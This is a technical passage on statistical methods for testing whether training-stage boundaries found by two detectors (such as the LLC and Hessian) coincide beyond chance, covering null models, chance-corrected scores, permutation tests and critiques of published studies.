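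A shared pattern in time can also be mistaken for a connection, as the flood data show. Donges and colleagues compared 3,468 floods and 1,152 outbreaks from 1950 to 2009 with 1,000 simulated datasets in which events were equally likely at any time. More than half of the outbreaks had a flood in the same country in the preceding 12 months, a larger share than in the simulations. But the researchers caution that floods and epidemics in tropical countries both cluster in the rainy season, so unrelated events in successive rainy seasons could produce a significant result. A similar problem arises in training if both detectors tend to report early boundaries, for instance because both work on a logarithmic axis.

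### Steps, log steps or checkpoints

Under a null model that makes every step equally likely, only one boundary in 500 would fall in the first 1,000 steps of the regression run, on average. The LLC has a boundary at step 1,000, and a set of four random boundaries would include one that early less than 1% of the time. Hoogland and colleagues measured slopes against the logarithm of the step and spaced their early checkpoints closely, and both choices make early boundaries easier to find.

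One alternative is to make boundaries uniform in the logarithm of the step, so that one is as likely to fall between 1,000 and 2,000 as between 100,000 and 200,000. Let the axis run from step 100 to step 500,000, and let the tolerance be a factor of 2. The windows then cover steps 500 to 2,000 and everything from 20,000 onwards, so their share of the axis is

c = (ln 4 + ln 25) / ln 5,000 = 0.54

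The probability that a single random boundary has a match is therefore 0.54. The probability of two matches, using the same formula as before, is 0.292 − 0.058 = 0.23. Both probabilities depend on where the axis starts. If it starts at step 1, they fall to 0.35 and 0.10, because more random boundaries land in the first 500 steps, where there is nothing to match.

The third null model picks checkpoints at random, because a detector can only report steps where a checkpoint was saved. The regression run has both evenly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints, so this null model is a mixture of the other two if the logarithmic checkpoints start at step 1.

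Here is how often two random boundaries get at least as many matches as the Hessian boundaries under each null model:

| Random boundaries | At least one match, ±10,000 steps | Two matches, ±20,000 steps | Two matches, factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in steps | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Uniform in log steps, from step 100 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Random checkpoints | about 0.70 | about 0.17 | about 0.35 |

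Random boundaries match most often when the tolerance is set on one axis (steps or log steps) and the boundaries are placed uniformly on the other. With a tolerance of ±10,000 steps, the window around step 1,000 covers 55% of the log axis, so boundaries placed uniformly in log steps land in it most of the time. With a tolerance of a factor of 2, 96% of boundaries placed uniformly in steps land at step 20,000 or later, where the windows cover every step. It's therefore sensible to use the same axis for the tolerance and the null model, or at least to check how much of the null model's axis each window covers.

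The best null model places boundaries where the scored detector would put them if it had no connection with the reference. None of the three does this perfectly. Random checkpoints come closest to what a detector can report, but about a quarter of the checkpoints lie in the first 1,000 steps, and a detector that smooths its curve would rarely mark so many early boundaries. The choice of null model would matter less if all three gave small probabilities, but none of the nine values is below 0.05, so the matches between the Hessian and LLC boundaries could easily be chance. That doesn't show the two signals are unrelated, because two boundaries provide very little evidence either way.

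### The benchmark's chance simulation

If a score has no simple formula for its chance level, a researcher can estimate that level by scoring many random boundary sets. Van den Burg and Williams did this to check whether chance could explain the high agreement among their annotators, whose median scores were about 0.9 on F1 and 0.8 on covering.

For each series, they simulated five annotators. Each annotator's number of changes was drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.295, the average number that a human annotator marked per series, and the changes were placed uniformly at random, excluding the first and last points. They scored each simulated annotator against the other four, averaged the five scores, and repeated this 100,000 times. The p-value for a series was the share of simulated averages at least as high as the human one. Real and simulated lists both received the added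 boundary at the first time step, so the guaranteed match there also raised the chance level.

The simulation covered 42 series, the 37 real ones and five artificial ones used to check the annotators. On F1, agreement among the annotators beat chance at the 0.05 level on all but one series. That series has 15 observations, so a tolerance of five points on either side of a change can cover 11 of the 13 positions the simulation allows. On covering, agreement failed to beat chance on eleven series, two of them narrowly (p = 0.051 and 0.052). Van den Burg and Williams attribute the difference to disagreement among the annotators, which covering penalises more than F1 does.

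The simulation uses the same average number of changes for every series, so a low p-value can reflect agreement on the number of changes alone, not on their positions. For example, all five annotators marked no changes in a series called *bank*, and its p-value is 0.000 on both scores because five simulated annotators would all mark nothing only about once in 100,000 tries.

The test is too lenient for series with many changes. Annotators marked an average of 9.6 changes in a series of 675 measurements from a well. If four random annotators marked changes at that rate, the windows around their marks would cover about 47% of the series, compared with about 14% at the simulation's rate. For training runs, it is better to place as many random boundaries as the detector found, so that the comparison tests their positions. Tests that rearrange the observed data can also preserve the gaps between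 boundaries.

### Distances from random boundaries

Distance scores have chance levels too, and some need no simulation. Essick, Mo and Katsavounidis (2020), in *A Coincidence Null-Test for Poisson-Distributed Events*, worked on gravitational-wave detectors, where thousands of sensors record disturbances that might explain a signal. They calculate the probability that a random time falls within τ of the nearest event, where τ is the distance actually observed, so nobody has to choose a tolerance. If events occur at a constant average rate λ, the probability is

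1 − e^(−2λτ)

With four LLC boundaries in 500,000 steps, this gives 0.09 for the Hessian boundary at step 120,000, which is 6,000 steps from the nearest LLC boundary, and 0.26 for the one at step 20,000, which is 19,000 steps from the nearest. The exact shares of the run within those distances of an LLC boundary are 0.086 and 0.268.

The rate is itself uncertain when it comes from so few events. Essick and colleagues allow for this by averaging over the possible rates, which changes the formula to

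1 − (1 + 2τ/T)^−(N + 1)

where N is the number of events observed in time T. The probability for the boundary at 120,000 rises to 0.11.

Picking the closer of the two Hessian boundaries requires another correction. The probability that at least one of two random boundaries lands within 6,000 steps of an LLC boundary is 1 − (1 − 0.086)² = 0.16. Essick and colleagues face a similar problem when they try several thresholds for the strength of a disturbance and keep the smallest probability. They measure how small that minimum gets at randomly selected times instead of treating it as an ordinary p-value.

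The average gap looks more favourable to the Hessian. On average, its boundaries are 12,500 steps from the nearest LLC boundary, compared with 55,700 for a uniformly random boundary. Two random boundaries have an average gap of 12,500 steps or less about 6% of the time. The Hausdorff distance also counts the LLC boundaries that the Hessian misses. It is 200,000 steps for the Hessian, and 58% of random pairs do at least as well. Reporting only the score with the smallest probability would therefore exaggerate the agreement, as would choosing the tolerance afterwards.

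### Scores corrected for chance

A chance-corrected score puts the chance level at zero:

corrected score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

*Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) presents this as a general method for comparing two divisions of the same data. The corrected score is at most 1 and averages 0 for unrelated divisions, as long as the null model used to calculate the expected score is right.

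For F1, the expected score is 2/(nA + nB) times the expected number of matches. Two uniformly random boundaries have 0.279 matches with the LLC set on average at ±10,000 steps, so the expected F1 is 0.093. The Hessian's F1 of 1/3 becomes

(0.333 − 0.093) / (1 − 0.093) = 0.27

With boundaries that are uniform in log steps, the expected F1 is 0.322 and the corrected score is only 0.02.

The corrected score also depends on the choice of maximum. It is 0.27 with a maximum of 1 and 0.42 with 2/3, the highest F1 these two lists can reach. Using 1 counts the difference in list lengths as disagreement, while using 2/3 measures only how well the shorter list's boundaries are placed. Either maximum is reasonable if it is reported with the score.

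A corrected score well above zero can easily arise by chance. The score of 0.27 at ±10,000 steps comes from a single match, which two randomly placed boundaries get about a quarter of the time. The formula uses the average of the random scores but not their spread, so the probability of doing as well by chance should be reported with the corrected score.

*A Nonparametric Approach for Multiple Change Point Analysis of Multivariate Data* (2013) recommends the adjusted Rand index (ARI), the best-known score of this type, for comparing two estimated sets of changes when neither is known to be right. But *Random Forests for Change Point Detection* (2022) points out that the ARI's expected value is significantly above zero for random divisions into unbroken segments.

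The correct chance level for the ordinary Rand index is easy to derive if boundaries are uniform in steps. Two steps a fraction d of the run apart are in the same stage if neither of the two random boundaries falls between them, which has probability (1 − d)². Averaging the probability of agreement with the LLC stages over all pairs of steps gives an expected Rand index of 0.682. The Hessian's Rand index is 0.683, so its corrected score is about 0.003, compared with an ARI of 0.42. Nearly all of the apparent agreement arises because both divisions consist of a few unbroken stages.

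Corrections for chance can also be too small because they ignore the tolerance. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) adapts Scott's π, a measure of agreement between annotators, to boundaries in text. It estimates chance agreement by squaring the share of possible positions that the annotators marked as boundaries. The LLC and Hessian sets have six boundaries in total across 2 × 190 checkpoints, so the estimate is 0.00025. The observed agreement includes credit for near misses, but the chance estimate counts only exact matches, so the correction makes practically no difference when boundaries are sparse.

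### Affiliation metrics

In *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022) correct each distance separately. Their affiliation metrics are versions of precision and recall for anomalies, which can be single points or longer stretches. The single-point version also works for stage boundaries.

They first divide the run into zones, one for each reference boundary, with borders halfway between neighbouring boundaries. A scored boundary belongs to the zone it falls in. Its score is the probability that a random point in the same zone would be at least as far from the reference boundary:

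score = 1 − (d + min(d, m)) / length of the zone

Here d is the distance to the reference boundary, and m is the distance from that boundary to the nearer edge of its zone. The minimum is needed because points in the zone farther than m from the boundary all lie on one side of it.

| LLC boundary | Zone (steps) | Hessian boundary in the zone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 to 20,500 | 20,000 | 0.02 |
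| 40,000 | 20,500 to 83,000 | none | 0 for recall |
| 126,000 | 83,000 to 223,000 | 120,000 | 0.91 |
| 320,000 | 223,000 to 500,000 | none | 0 for recall |

Precision is the average score over the zones that contain a scored boundary, which is 0.47. Recall is the average over all four zones, using the closest scored boundary in each, which is 0.23. If a zone contained several scored boundaries, precision would first average their scores within the zone, so a detector couldn't raise its precision much by reporting many boundaries around one easily detected change.

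This method needs no tolerance, but its results can change abruptly at the border of a zone. The Hessian boundary at 20,000 is in the zone around 1,000, 500 steps before the border with the zone around 40,000. If it were just past that border, its score would rise from 0.02 to 0.38 and precision would rise to 0.65. Its position is only approximate, so the data aren't precise enough to show which value is right. On a log axis starting at step 100, the boundary belongs to the zone around 40,000 and precision is 0.69.

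Huet and colleagues interpret a value of about 0.5 as no better than a random prediction. This is correct for precision, because a random point in a zone scores 0.5 on average. For recall, it is correct only if every zone contains one random prediction. Two uniformly random boundaries leave at least two of the four LLC zones empty, and their expected recall is only 0.22. The Hessian's recall of 0.23 is therefore at chance level, although comparing it with 0.5 makes it look much worse than random.

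Too many boundaries can inflate F1. Marking every step as a boundary gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2/3. Huet and colleagues saw this effect when they tested a deliberately uninformative method that marked almost everything. On data from a water-treatment plant, the method's F1 was 0.69, higher than two of the three real detectors (0.64 and 0.68). Its precision of 0.53 showed, though, that it was hardly better than random.

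*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of four real anomaly detectors with those of random predictions. The affiliation F1 averaged 0.840 for the real detectors and 0.593 for the random predictions. For an F1 with a time tolerance, the averages were 0.755 and 0.134. Both scores ranked real detectors above random predictions about equally reliably, with an AUC of 0.93 for the affiliation F1 and 0.94 for the F1 with a time tolerance (0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation). An affiliation F1 of 0.6 can therefore be a chance result, even though the method corrects each distance for chance.

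## Permutation tests for agreement

A permutation test estimates how often unrelated boundaries would score as high as the real ones by rearranging the real data. It works for any score:

1. Choose a score, such as the number of matches at a fixed tolerance, and compute it for the two real boundary sets.
2. Rearrange one side at random, so that any connection between the two sets disappears, and compute the score again. Do this m times.
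3. Count the rearrangements that score at least as high as the real data. If there are b of them, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

For a distance such as the Hausdorff distance, b counts the rearrangements with a distance no larger than the real one.

The added 1s count the real arrangement. If the two sets have no connection, the real arrangement is one more random draw and is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1, so the chance of getting p ≤ 0.05 is at most 5%. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of a researcher who runs 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, none of which has any real effect. With the simpler formula b/m, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero, and they stay significant under any correction for multiple testing.

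If there are few possible arrangements, a researcher can score all of them, including the real one. The p-value is then the share of arrangements that score at least as high as the real one. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that the formula for random draws also gives such a share if the real arrangement is counted as one of the draws.

The choice of rearrangement matters more than the formula. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) compared ways of randomising recordings of brain activity from 121 people listening to a story. They found that the usual methods aren't interchangeable, because each one implies a different null hypothesis. Boundary sets can be rearranged in at least four ways, which also imply different null hypotheses and so aren't interchangeable.

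### Shuffling the order of the stages

The first way is to cut the run into its stages, shuffle them, and record the new boundaries. This keeps the number of boundaries and the length of each stage. The null hypothesis is that every order of these lengths was equally likely, whatever the other detector found.

The five LLC stages last 1, 39, 86, 194 and 180 thousand steps and can be arranged in 5! = 120 orders. With a tolerance of ±10,000 steps, the real order has one match with the Hessian boundaries at 20,000 and 120,000. Another order has a match only if one of its boundaries falls between 10,000 and 30,000 or between 110,000 and 130,000. A boundary's position is the total length of the stages before it, and the only totals in either range are 39 + 86 = 125 thousand and 1 + 39 + 86 = 126 thousand.

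- The stages of 39 and 86 thousand steps come first, in either order, in 2 × 6 = 12 orders.
- The stages of 1, 39 and 86 thousand steps fill the first three places in 6 × 2 = 12 orders.
- Four orders belong to both groups, because they start with 39 and 86 in either order and continue with 1.

That leaves 12 + 12 − 4 = 20 orders, so p = 20/120 = 0.17.

At a tolerance of ±20,000 steps, the real order has two matches. A second match requires a boundary at or before step 40,000, which happens only if the run starts with the 1,000-step or 39,000-step stage. Eight of the 20 orders above start with the 86,000-step stage, so they can't have two matches. The other 12 have two, so p = 12/120 = 0.10.

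No order has more matches than the real one at either tolerance, so counting only the orders that score strictly higher would give p = 0 both times. This mistake is easy to make with formulas like the one Siegmund and colleagues give for their simulation tests, which is 1 minus the cumulative distribution at the observed count. The cumulative distribution usually includes ties, and subtracting it then excludes them from the p-value.

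Neither test could have given a p-value below 0.05. With 120 orders, the smallest possible value is 1/120, or 0.008, if only one order has the best score, but a count of matches takes so few values that many orders tie for it. A p-value of 0.10 or 0.17 is the strongest result these two lists could have produced, so it is very weak evidence against a connection.

Having fewer stages raises the lowest p-value the test can give. The three stages in the Hessian set, of 20, 100 and 380 thousand steps, have only six possible orders. Shuffling them instead of the LLC stages gives p = 2/6 at ±10,000 steps and 1/6 at ±20,000 steps, the lowest value possible. Drawing thousands of random shuffles doesn't help, because they repeat the same six orders. Four stages allow 24 orders and a minimum p of 0.04, so a single run needs at least four stages of different lengths to reach the 0.05 level. Stages of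 equal length reduce the number of distinct orders. If all the stages are equally long, every order gives the same boundaries and p is always 1.

The p-value for the same 120 orders can change with the score. The average gap from a Hessian boundary to the nearest LLC boundary is at most 12,500 steps in the same 12 orders, so p is again 0.10. The Hausdorff distance is at most 200,000 steps whenever one of the two longest stages comes last, which happens in 48 orders, so p is 0.40.

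The null hypothesis is questionable for training runs because stages often get longer as training goes on. Many of the 120 orders put the 1,000-step stage near the end, where the LLC rule would be unlikely to find a stage that short. Two detectors that both find short stages early and long ones late can agree better than most shuffles do, even if their boundaries don't otherwise correspond. Shuffling lengths on a logarithmic axis doesn't solve this, because the LLC stages then mostly get shorter with time. The result also depends on where the axis starts. With a tolerance of a factor of 2, two matches occur in 32 of the 120 orders if the axis starts at step 100 and in 12 if it starts at step 1.

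Siegmund and colleagues offer a looser version of this test. Their software builds each artificial series by drawing from the observed gaps with replacement, so a long gap can appear twice or not at all. This avoids the limit of six orders, but three observed gaps still provide very little information. They warn that the results are only approximate if successive events are correlated.

### Shifting one set around the run

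Another rearrangement shifts all the boundaries in one set by the same number of steps, wrapping any that pass the end of the run back to the start. This keeps the spacing within the set and changes only its position relative to the other set. Shifting the Hessian boundaries this way gives at least one match within ±10,000 steps in 27% of all possible shifts and two matches within ±20,000 steps in 8%.

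| What is rearranged | At least one match, ±10,000 steps | Two matches, ±20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the five LLC stages | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Order of the three Hessian stages | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Position of the Hessian set | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Testing shifts at every step instead of every 5,000th gives nearly the same p-value, because all the shifts with two matches lie in one unbroken block 40,000 steps wide.

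Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, studied this kind of test for gravitational-wave detectors and pairs of neurons. Shifting suits these data because it preserves the dependence between nearby measurements within each series. They prove that it limits false positives if both series are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. For a single event, the guarantee is most useful when the event is near the middle of the recording.

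Both conditions are a problem for training runs. A network learns quickly at first and slowly later, so boundaries aren't equally likely at all times, and some of the most interesting ones come very early. Wrapping the run around also joins a trained network to an untrained one. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) avoids wrapping by comparing a segment of one series with shifted segments of the other, from N steps earlier to N steps later. Only the series that moves has to be stationary. The conservative version of the test rejects independence at level α only if the unshifted score is among the top α(N + 1) of the 2N + 1 scores. At the 0.05 level, this requires at least 39 scores, and with exactly 39 the unshifted score must rank first. This version has about half the power of the approximate one. It also needs data beyond both ends of the segment, which a training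 run doesn't have.

### Pairing detectors across seeds

Training the same network with several seeds allows a test that doesn't require stationarity. The test runs both detectors on every seed and averages their agreement over the same-seed pairs. It then randomly shuffles the second detector's boundary lists among the seeds, using each list once, and recomputes the average. If the detectors respond to something specific to each run, the same-seed pairs should agree better than the shuffled ones.

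Re-pairing the seeds separates agreement specific to each run from agreement due to timing that all runs share. Suppose the learning rate drops at step 100,000 in every run, and both detectors react to the drop. Their boundaries will agree closely within each seed, and shuffling the stages may well give a small p-value. But one seed's LLC boundary will be just as close to another seed's Hessian boundary, so re-pairing the seeds leaves the score unchanged. The score also stays the same if the agreement comes from something else the runs share, such as the spacing of checkpoints or both detectors' tendency to place boundaries early.

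*A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (2021) describes the same idea for repeated experiments and calls it session permutation. The test works with any measure of similarity and allows each series to change over time in any way, as long as the repeats are independent. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) cautions that a similar test, which shuffles the trials in recordings of neurons, tests whether the two recordings are independent but also whether the trials all follow the same distribution. If two of five training runs used a higher learning rate, both detectors might place their boundaries earlier in those two runs, and same-seed pairs would agree better for that reason alone. All the runs should therefore have the same settings apart from the seed.

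Suppose the first detector finds one boundary in each of five seeds, at 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 thousand steps, and the second detector always finds it 1,000 steps later. There are 120 ways to pair the seeds, and only the correct one has an average gap as small as 1,000 steps, so p = 1/120. If the score instead counts matches within ±10,000 steps, 13 of the 120 pairings match every boundary, and p rises to 0.11 because the tolerance is wide enough to hide most of the variation between seeds. Scoring by distance, or with a tolerance smaller than that variation, works better here.

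If the seeds don't vary, every pairing scores the same and p is 1, however closely the detectors agree. The regression network is a poor candidate for this test because its five seeds barely differed. The modular addition runs of Hu and colleagues are more promising because they did vary between seeds. A large p-value from cross-seed pairing can mean that the agreement comes from a timetable shared by all the seeds, or that the seeds are too similar or too few to tell.

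Similar seeds can also mislead when a stage-shuffling test combines several runs. Three stages have six possible orders, so shuffling each of five runs separately gives 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations and lowers the smallest possible p-value from 1/6 to 1/7,776. But if all five runs have the same boundaries, the test counts one coincidental match five times. Shuffling all five runs in the same order preserves the dependence between them and keeps the smallest possible p-value at 1/6.

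### Rerunning the detector on surrogate signals

The other three methods move boundaries that a detector has already found. A surrogate test instead generates artificial curves that resemble the detector's signal but have no connection with the other detector, then runs the full detection rule on each curve. The resulting boundary sets therefore reflect the detector's smoothing, its minimum stage length and the steps at which it can report a boundary. The number of boundaries can also vary from set to set, as it would with real signals.

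The hard part is generating suitable curves. Shuffling a curve's values over time is the worst option, because it turns a smooth curve into noise. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) studies this failure with random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. Two unrelated walks often appear strongly correlated because both drift slowly. In its experiment, with 300 simulated datasets at each sample size and 199 permutations of one walk's values per dataset, the test is miscalibrated for the walks but valid for their independent steps. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) also finds that a permutation test can have a false-positive rate very different from the intended one if the observations are uncorrelated but dependent, even with unlimited data.

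Phase scrambling splits a curve into waves of different frequencies and shifts each wave by a random amount, which preserves how strongly nearby values resemble each other. This suits a recording that fluctuates around a constant level. But a training curve usually has a one-way trend, such as a falling loss, and phase scrambling would turn that trend into waves spread over the whole run. A more realistic surrogate would keep the smooth overall trend and randomise only the smaller rises and falls around it. The researcher then has to decide which part of the curve is trend. If they count a real plateau as trend, it will appear in every surrogate and the test will miss it.

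The most realistic surrogate for a training curve is often the same detector's curve from another seed, which needs no model of the signal. The test then becomes cross-seed pairing, which requires several runs.

### Stage shuffling in brain imaging

Brain researchers already use stage shuffling to compare two sets of boundaries. In *Discovering event structure in continuous narrative perception and memory*, Baldassano, Chen and colleagues (2017) scanned 17 people while they watched the first 50 minutes of an episode of the television series *Sherlock*. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to the activity in each brain region, with one state for each event in the story. Four other people divided the same footage into scenes. The average F1 between pairs of these four was 0.63, and the researchers kept the boundaries that at least two of them marked, which gave 54 scenes.

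Several details of the comparison would carry over well to training runs. Baldassano and colleagues refitted the model with 54 events in every region, so that no region could score higher just by having more boundaries. They set the tolerance at three scans, or 4.5 seconds, because the model was typically uncertain by about that much. They then shuffled the order of the events 1,000 times, keeping each event's duration, and compared the real share of matched boundaries with the shuffled shares. All four regions they tested agreed with the human scenes more than chance would explain. The p-values were 0.0135 and 0.0065 for two visual regions. For two regions that combine information over longer periods, they were 0.0011 (angular gyrus) and below 0.001 (posterior medial cortex).

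They also tested whether one region matched the scenes better than another by shuffling both regions' boundaries and recording the difference in their scores. The posterior medial cortex matched significantly better than the early visual cortex (p = 0.033), while the evidence for the angular gyrus was slightly weaker (p = 0.058). This separate test is necessary because a smaller p-value for one region doesn't show that it matches the scenes better than another.

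Dominey (2021), in *Narrative event segmentation in the cortical reservoir*, applied the same test to an artificial network. A reservoir is a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and stay fixed. Dominey fed 16 such networks, each with its own seed, a transcript of someone retelling the first 24 minutes of the *Sherlock* episode, and divided their activity into 40 events. Brain scans of 16 people who had watched those 24 minutes supplied another 40 events. With a tolerance of three scans and 1,000 shuffles, the three models gave these results:

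| Model | p-value against the brain boundaries |
|---|---|
| Reservoir network | 0.001 |
| Running average of the word vectors | 0.039 |
| Word vectors alone | 0.105 |

Each word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning, and the running average gives recent words more weight. The results suggest that the brain boundaries reflect some memory of earlier words. They don't establish that the reservoir matches the brain better than the simpler models do. That would require a test of the difference in scores.

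#### Converting scores to p-values through a normal curve

Baldassano and colleagues calculated how many standard deviations the real score lay above the shuffled average, then used a normal curve to convert that number to a p-value, instead of counting the shuffles that scored at least as high. Geirnaert and colleagues argue for a similar method when there are few permutations. They first transform each correlation so that its null distribution is close to normal, and they get accurate significance levels from three to five minutes of data.

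Converting a z-score to a p-value with a normal curve can fail badly when the score is a small count. Among the 120 orders of the LLC stages, the number of matches at ±10,000 steps averages 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The real count of 1 is 2.24 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to p = 0.013 on a normal curve, but the exact p-value is 0.17. At ±20,000 steps, the conversion gives 0.016 instead of 0.10. Both converted p-values would look significant, although the exact test can't produce a significant result at either tolerance.

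Dominey's study has an example of this too. In an earlier check, the models had to find the borders between eight short texts, and one running-average model with eight segments got p = 0.00000000721. Eight segment lengths have 40,320 orders, so even trying them all can't give a p-value below about 0.000025. The match may well be real, but a p-value that small comes from the normal curve rather than the shuffles.

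### Guan's test with equal time lags

A set of stages can also be tested against a network's behaviour instead of another list of boundaries. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) trained separate classifiers on 35 consecutive periods of Reddit posts and 56 of Yelp reviews, with ten seeds per period. A hidden Markov model fitted to the classifiers' weights divided the Reddit periods into 11 stages and the Yelp periods into 15. These stages come from changing data rather than a single training run, but the same test would work on checkpoints.

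If the stages are meaningful, a classifier trained on one period should score higher on other periods in the same stage than on periods in different stages. Scores were higher within stages by 0.109 on Reddit and 0.018 on Yelp, on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for the difficulty of each test period. However, periods in the same stage are usually close in time, and neighbouring periods tend to be similar wherever the boundaries are.

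Guan therefore grouped the pairs of periods by the time between them (the lag) and shuffled the labels "same stage" and "different stage" only within each group, so a pair three periods apart could swap labels only with other pairs three periods apart. The score was the average advantage of same-stage pairs over different-stage pairs at equal lags, with more weight on lags that had many pairs of both kinds. The advantage fell to 0.027 on Reddit and 0.0056 on Yelp, so closeness in time probably explains much of the original difference. Both scores were still far above those from shuffled labels, with p below 0.0001 on Reddit and p = 0.0001 on Yelp.

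These p-values are probably too small. Each period appears in dozens of pairs, and the test counts all ten seeds of a pair as separate observations, so the data contain much less independent information than the shuffling implies. Shuffling can also produce labels that don't fit any possible set of stages, such as putting periods 1 and 2 in the same stage, and 2 and 3 in the same stage, but 1 and 3 in different ones.

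Guan also divided each dataset into the same number of stages as the hidden Markov model did, but made their lengths as equal as possible. Before the lag adjustment, these arbitrary stages had an advantage of 0.104 on Reddit and 0.0167 on Yelp, or 95% and 91% of the advantage of the model's stages. Guan concludes that a few large shifts dominate each dataset and that almost any division into unbroken stages will catch them.

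Guan reports the remaining difference as significant, with p below 0.0001 on both datasets, but the test doesn't support much. Guan shuffled the model's stage labels across individual periods, then subtracted the same score for equal-length stages from the real score and every shuffled score. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how the scores rank, so the p-value would be the same with any other baseline. The test shows that the model's stages score higher than groups of periods scattered over the whole timeline, which equal-length stages would almost certainly do as well. Shuffling the order of the model's stage lengths would keep every stage unbroken and test whether it matters where the boundaries fall.

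### What a small p-value leaves open

A small p-value is evidence against a particular null hypothesis, not a measure of how well two sets agree. Ben-Yakov and Henson (2018), in *The Hippocampal Film Editor*, compared peaks of activity in the hippocampus with the moments when observers felt that one event in a film had ended and another had begun. They chose as many peaks as there were event boundaries, allowed a tolerance of one scan and shuffled the events 1,000 times. In an 8-minute film, 11 of 19 peaks matched a boundary (58%), with p = 0.008. In a two-hour film, 61 of 161 matched (38%), but p was below 0.001 because no shuffle had more than 36 matches. Agreement was weaker in the longer film, but the evidence against chance was stronger because the film had more boundaries.

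A significant total can include matches that arose by chance. Shuffled events in the long film sometimes had dozens of matches, so some of the 61 observed matches are probably coincidences, and the test can't identify which ones.

Two detectors that use the same checkpoints can also agree beyond chance for an uninteresting reason, such as both reacting to a brief training failure or a bad batch of data. Cross-seed pairing doesn't rule this out, because such accidents happen at different steps in different runs, so the agreement they cause looks run-specific. Retraining with the suspected cause changed gives better evidence. For example, if a detector's boundaries move when the learning rate schedule changes, the schedule is at least partly responsible for them.

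A p-value of 0.01 means that an arrangement drawn under the null hypothesis would score at least as high as the observed one about 1% of the time. This is different from the probability that the agreement is due to chance, which also depends on how plausible a connection was to begin with and how many pairs of detectors the researcher compared before reporting this one.

### Correcting for several tolerances

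The simplest way to correct for trying several tolerances is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tolerances tried. Baldassano and colleagues used it in a related analysis, where they tried 12 numbers of events. The correction is safe but often too strict for tolerances, because results at similar tolerances, such as ±10,000 and ±20,000 steps, are closely related.

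A permutation test can account for that relationship by scoring each rearrangement at the same tolerances as the real data and keeping the best result. The p-value is the share of rearrangements whose best result is at least as good as the real data's best result.

The best result can't simply be the highest number of matches or the highest F1. Neither can fall as the tolerance grows, so the widest tolerance would always win. The results have to be put on a common scale first, and the p-value at each tolerance provides one. For the LLC stages, the three tolerances give:

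| Tolerance | Matches in the real order | Orders with at least as many | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5,000 steps | 0 | 120 of 120 | 1.00 |
| ±10,000 steps | 1 | 20 of 120 | 0.17 |
| ±20,000 steps | 2 | 12 of 120 | 0.10 |

The smallest of the real order's three p-values is 0.10, and each of the other 119 orders is scored the same way. Twelve orders, including the real one, reach 0.10 at ±20,000 steps. Six more reach it at ±5,000 steps because they start with the 86,000-step and 39,000-step stages, which puts a boundary at 125,000, exactly 5,000 steps from the Hessian's. So 18 of the 120 orders do at least as well as the real one, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.15. The Bonferroni correction would give 0.30. Allowing every possible tolerance instead of these three still gives 0.15, because no additional orders reach 0.10.

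The same method covers other choices a researcher makes after seeing the data, such as the score, the axis or a one-sided window. The analysis of each rearrangement must be repeated with every option the researcher tried, including those left out of the final report. If the choices included the detector's smoothing, the detector must be rerun on each surrogate curve at every smoothing setting, because moving finished boundaries isn't enough.

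## Published claims of coinciding transitions, checked against chance

Researchers often report that changes in different measurements of a training run coincide, or that one change reliably comes before another. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 make such claims without calculating how often unrelated changes would line up equally well. The chance levels given here are new estimates based on the numbers published in those studies, but the controls are the researchers' own.

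### Several metrics changing in one band of epochs

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They ran five seeds for 600 epochs each, generated text at regular checkpoints, and called a generated word correct if it appeared in the training text. They report that several measurements change together between epochs 230 and 250:

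- The average length of correct words rises from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.
- The number of different incorrect words peaks and then falls.
- The dispersion of the word counts shifts. Hong and Hong count the correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words, then divide the variance of each count by its mean. Rare, independent events give a value near 1, as in a Poisson distribution.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution of counts is from a Poisson distribution, rises sharply for correct words.

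The loss curves show no such change. Hong and Hong argue that the shift cannot be an artefact of any one metric, because several independent metrics shift at the same time.

The band covers 20 of 600 epochs, so a random change has a 1 in 30 chance of landing in it. But nobody chose the band in advance. The relevant probability is that all the changes fall within 20 epochs of each other anywhere in the run. For k independent changes and a band that covers a share w of the run, it is

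k(1 − w)w^(k−1) + w^k

The first term covers cases where the earliest change has a full band after it and all the other changes fall in that band. The second covers cases where all the changes fall in the last band of the run.

| Independent changes | All within 20 epochs | All within 170 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |

Four independent changes within 20 epochs would be very strong evidence of a connection, but the metrics aren't independent, and the band may be wider than 20 epochs.

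Hong and Hong aren't consistent about when the transition happens. They date the faster growth of the correct vocabulary to steps 250–400 (they use "step" and "epoch" interchangeably), place the sudden changes in dispersion and KL divergence at step 350, and describe step 300 as approaching the transition. The band from 230 to 400 includes all these dates and is the 170 epochs in the last column. Hong and Hong give no rule for locating a change on a curve, so their method can't determine which dates are right.

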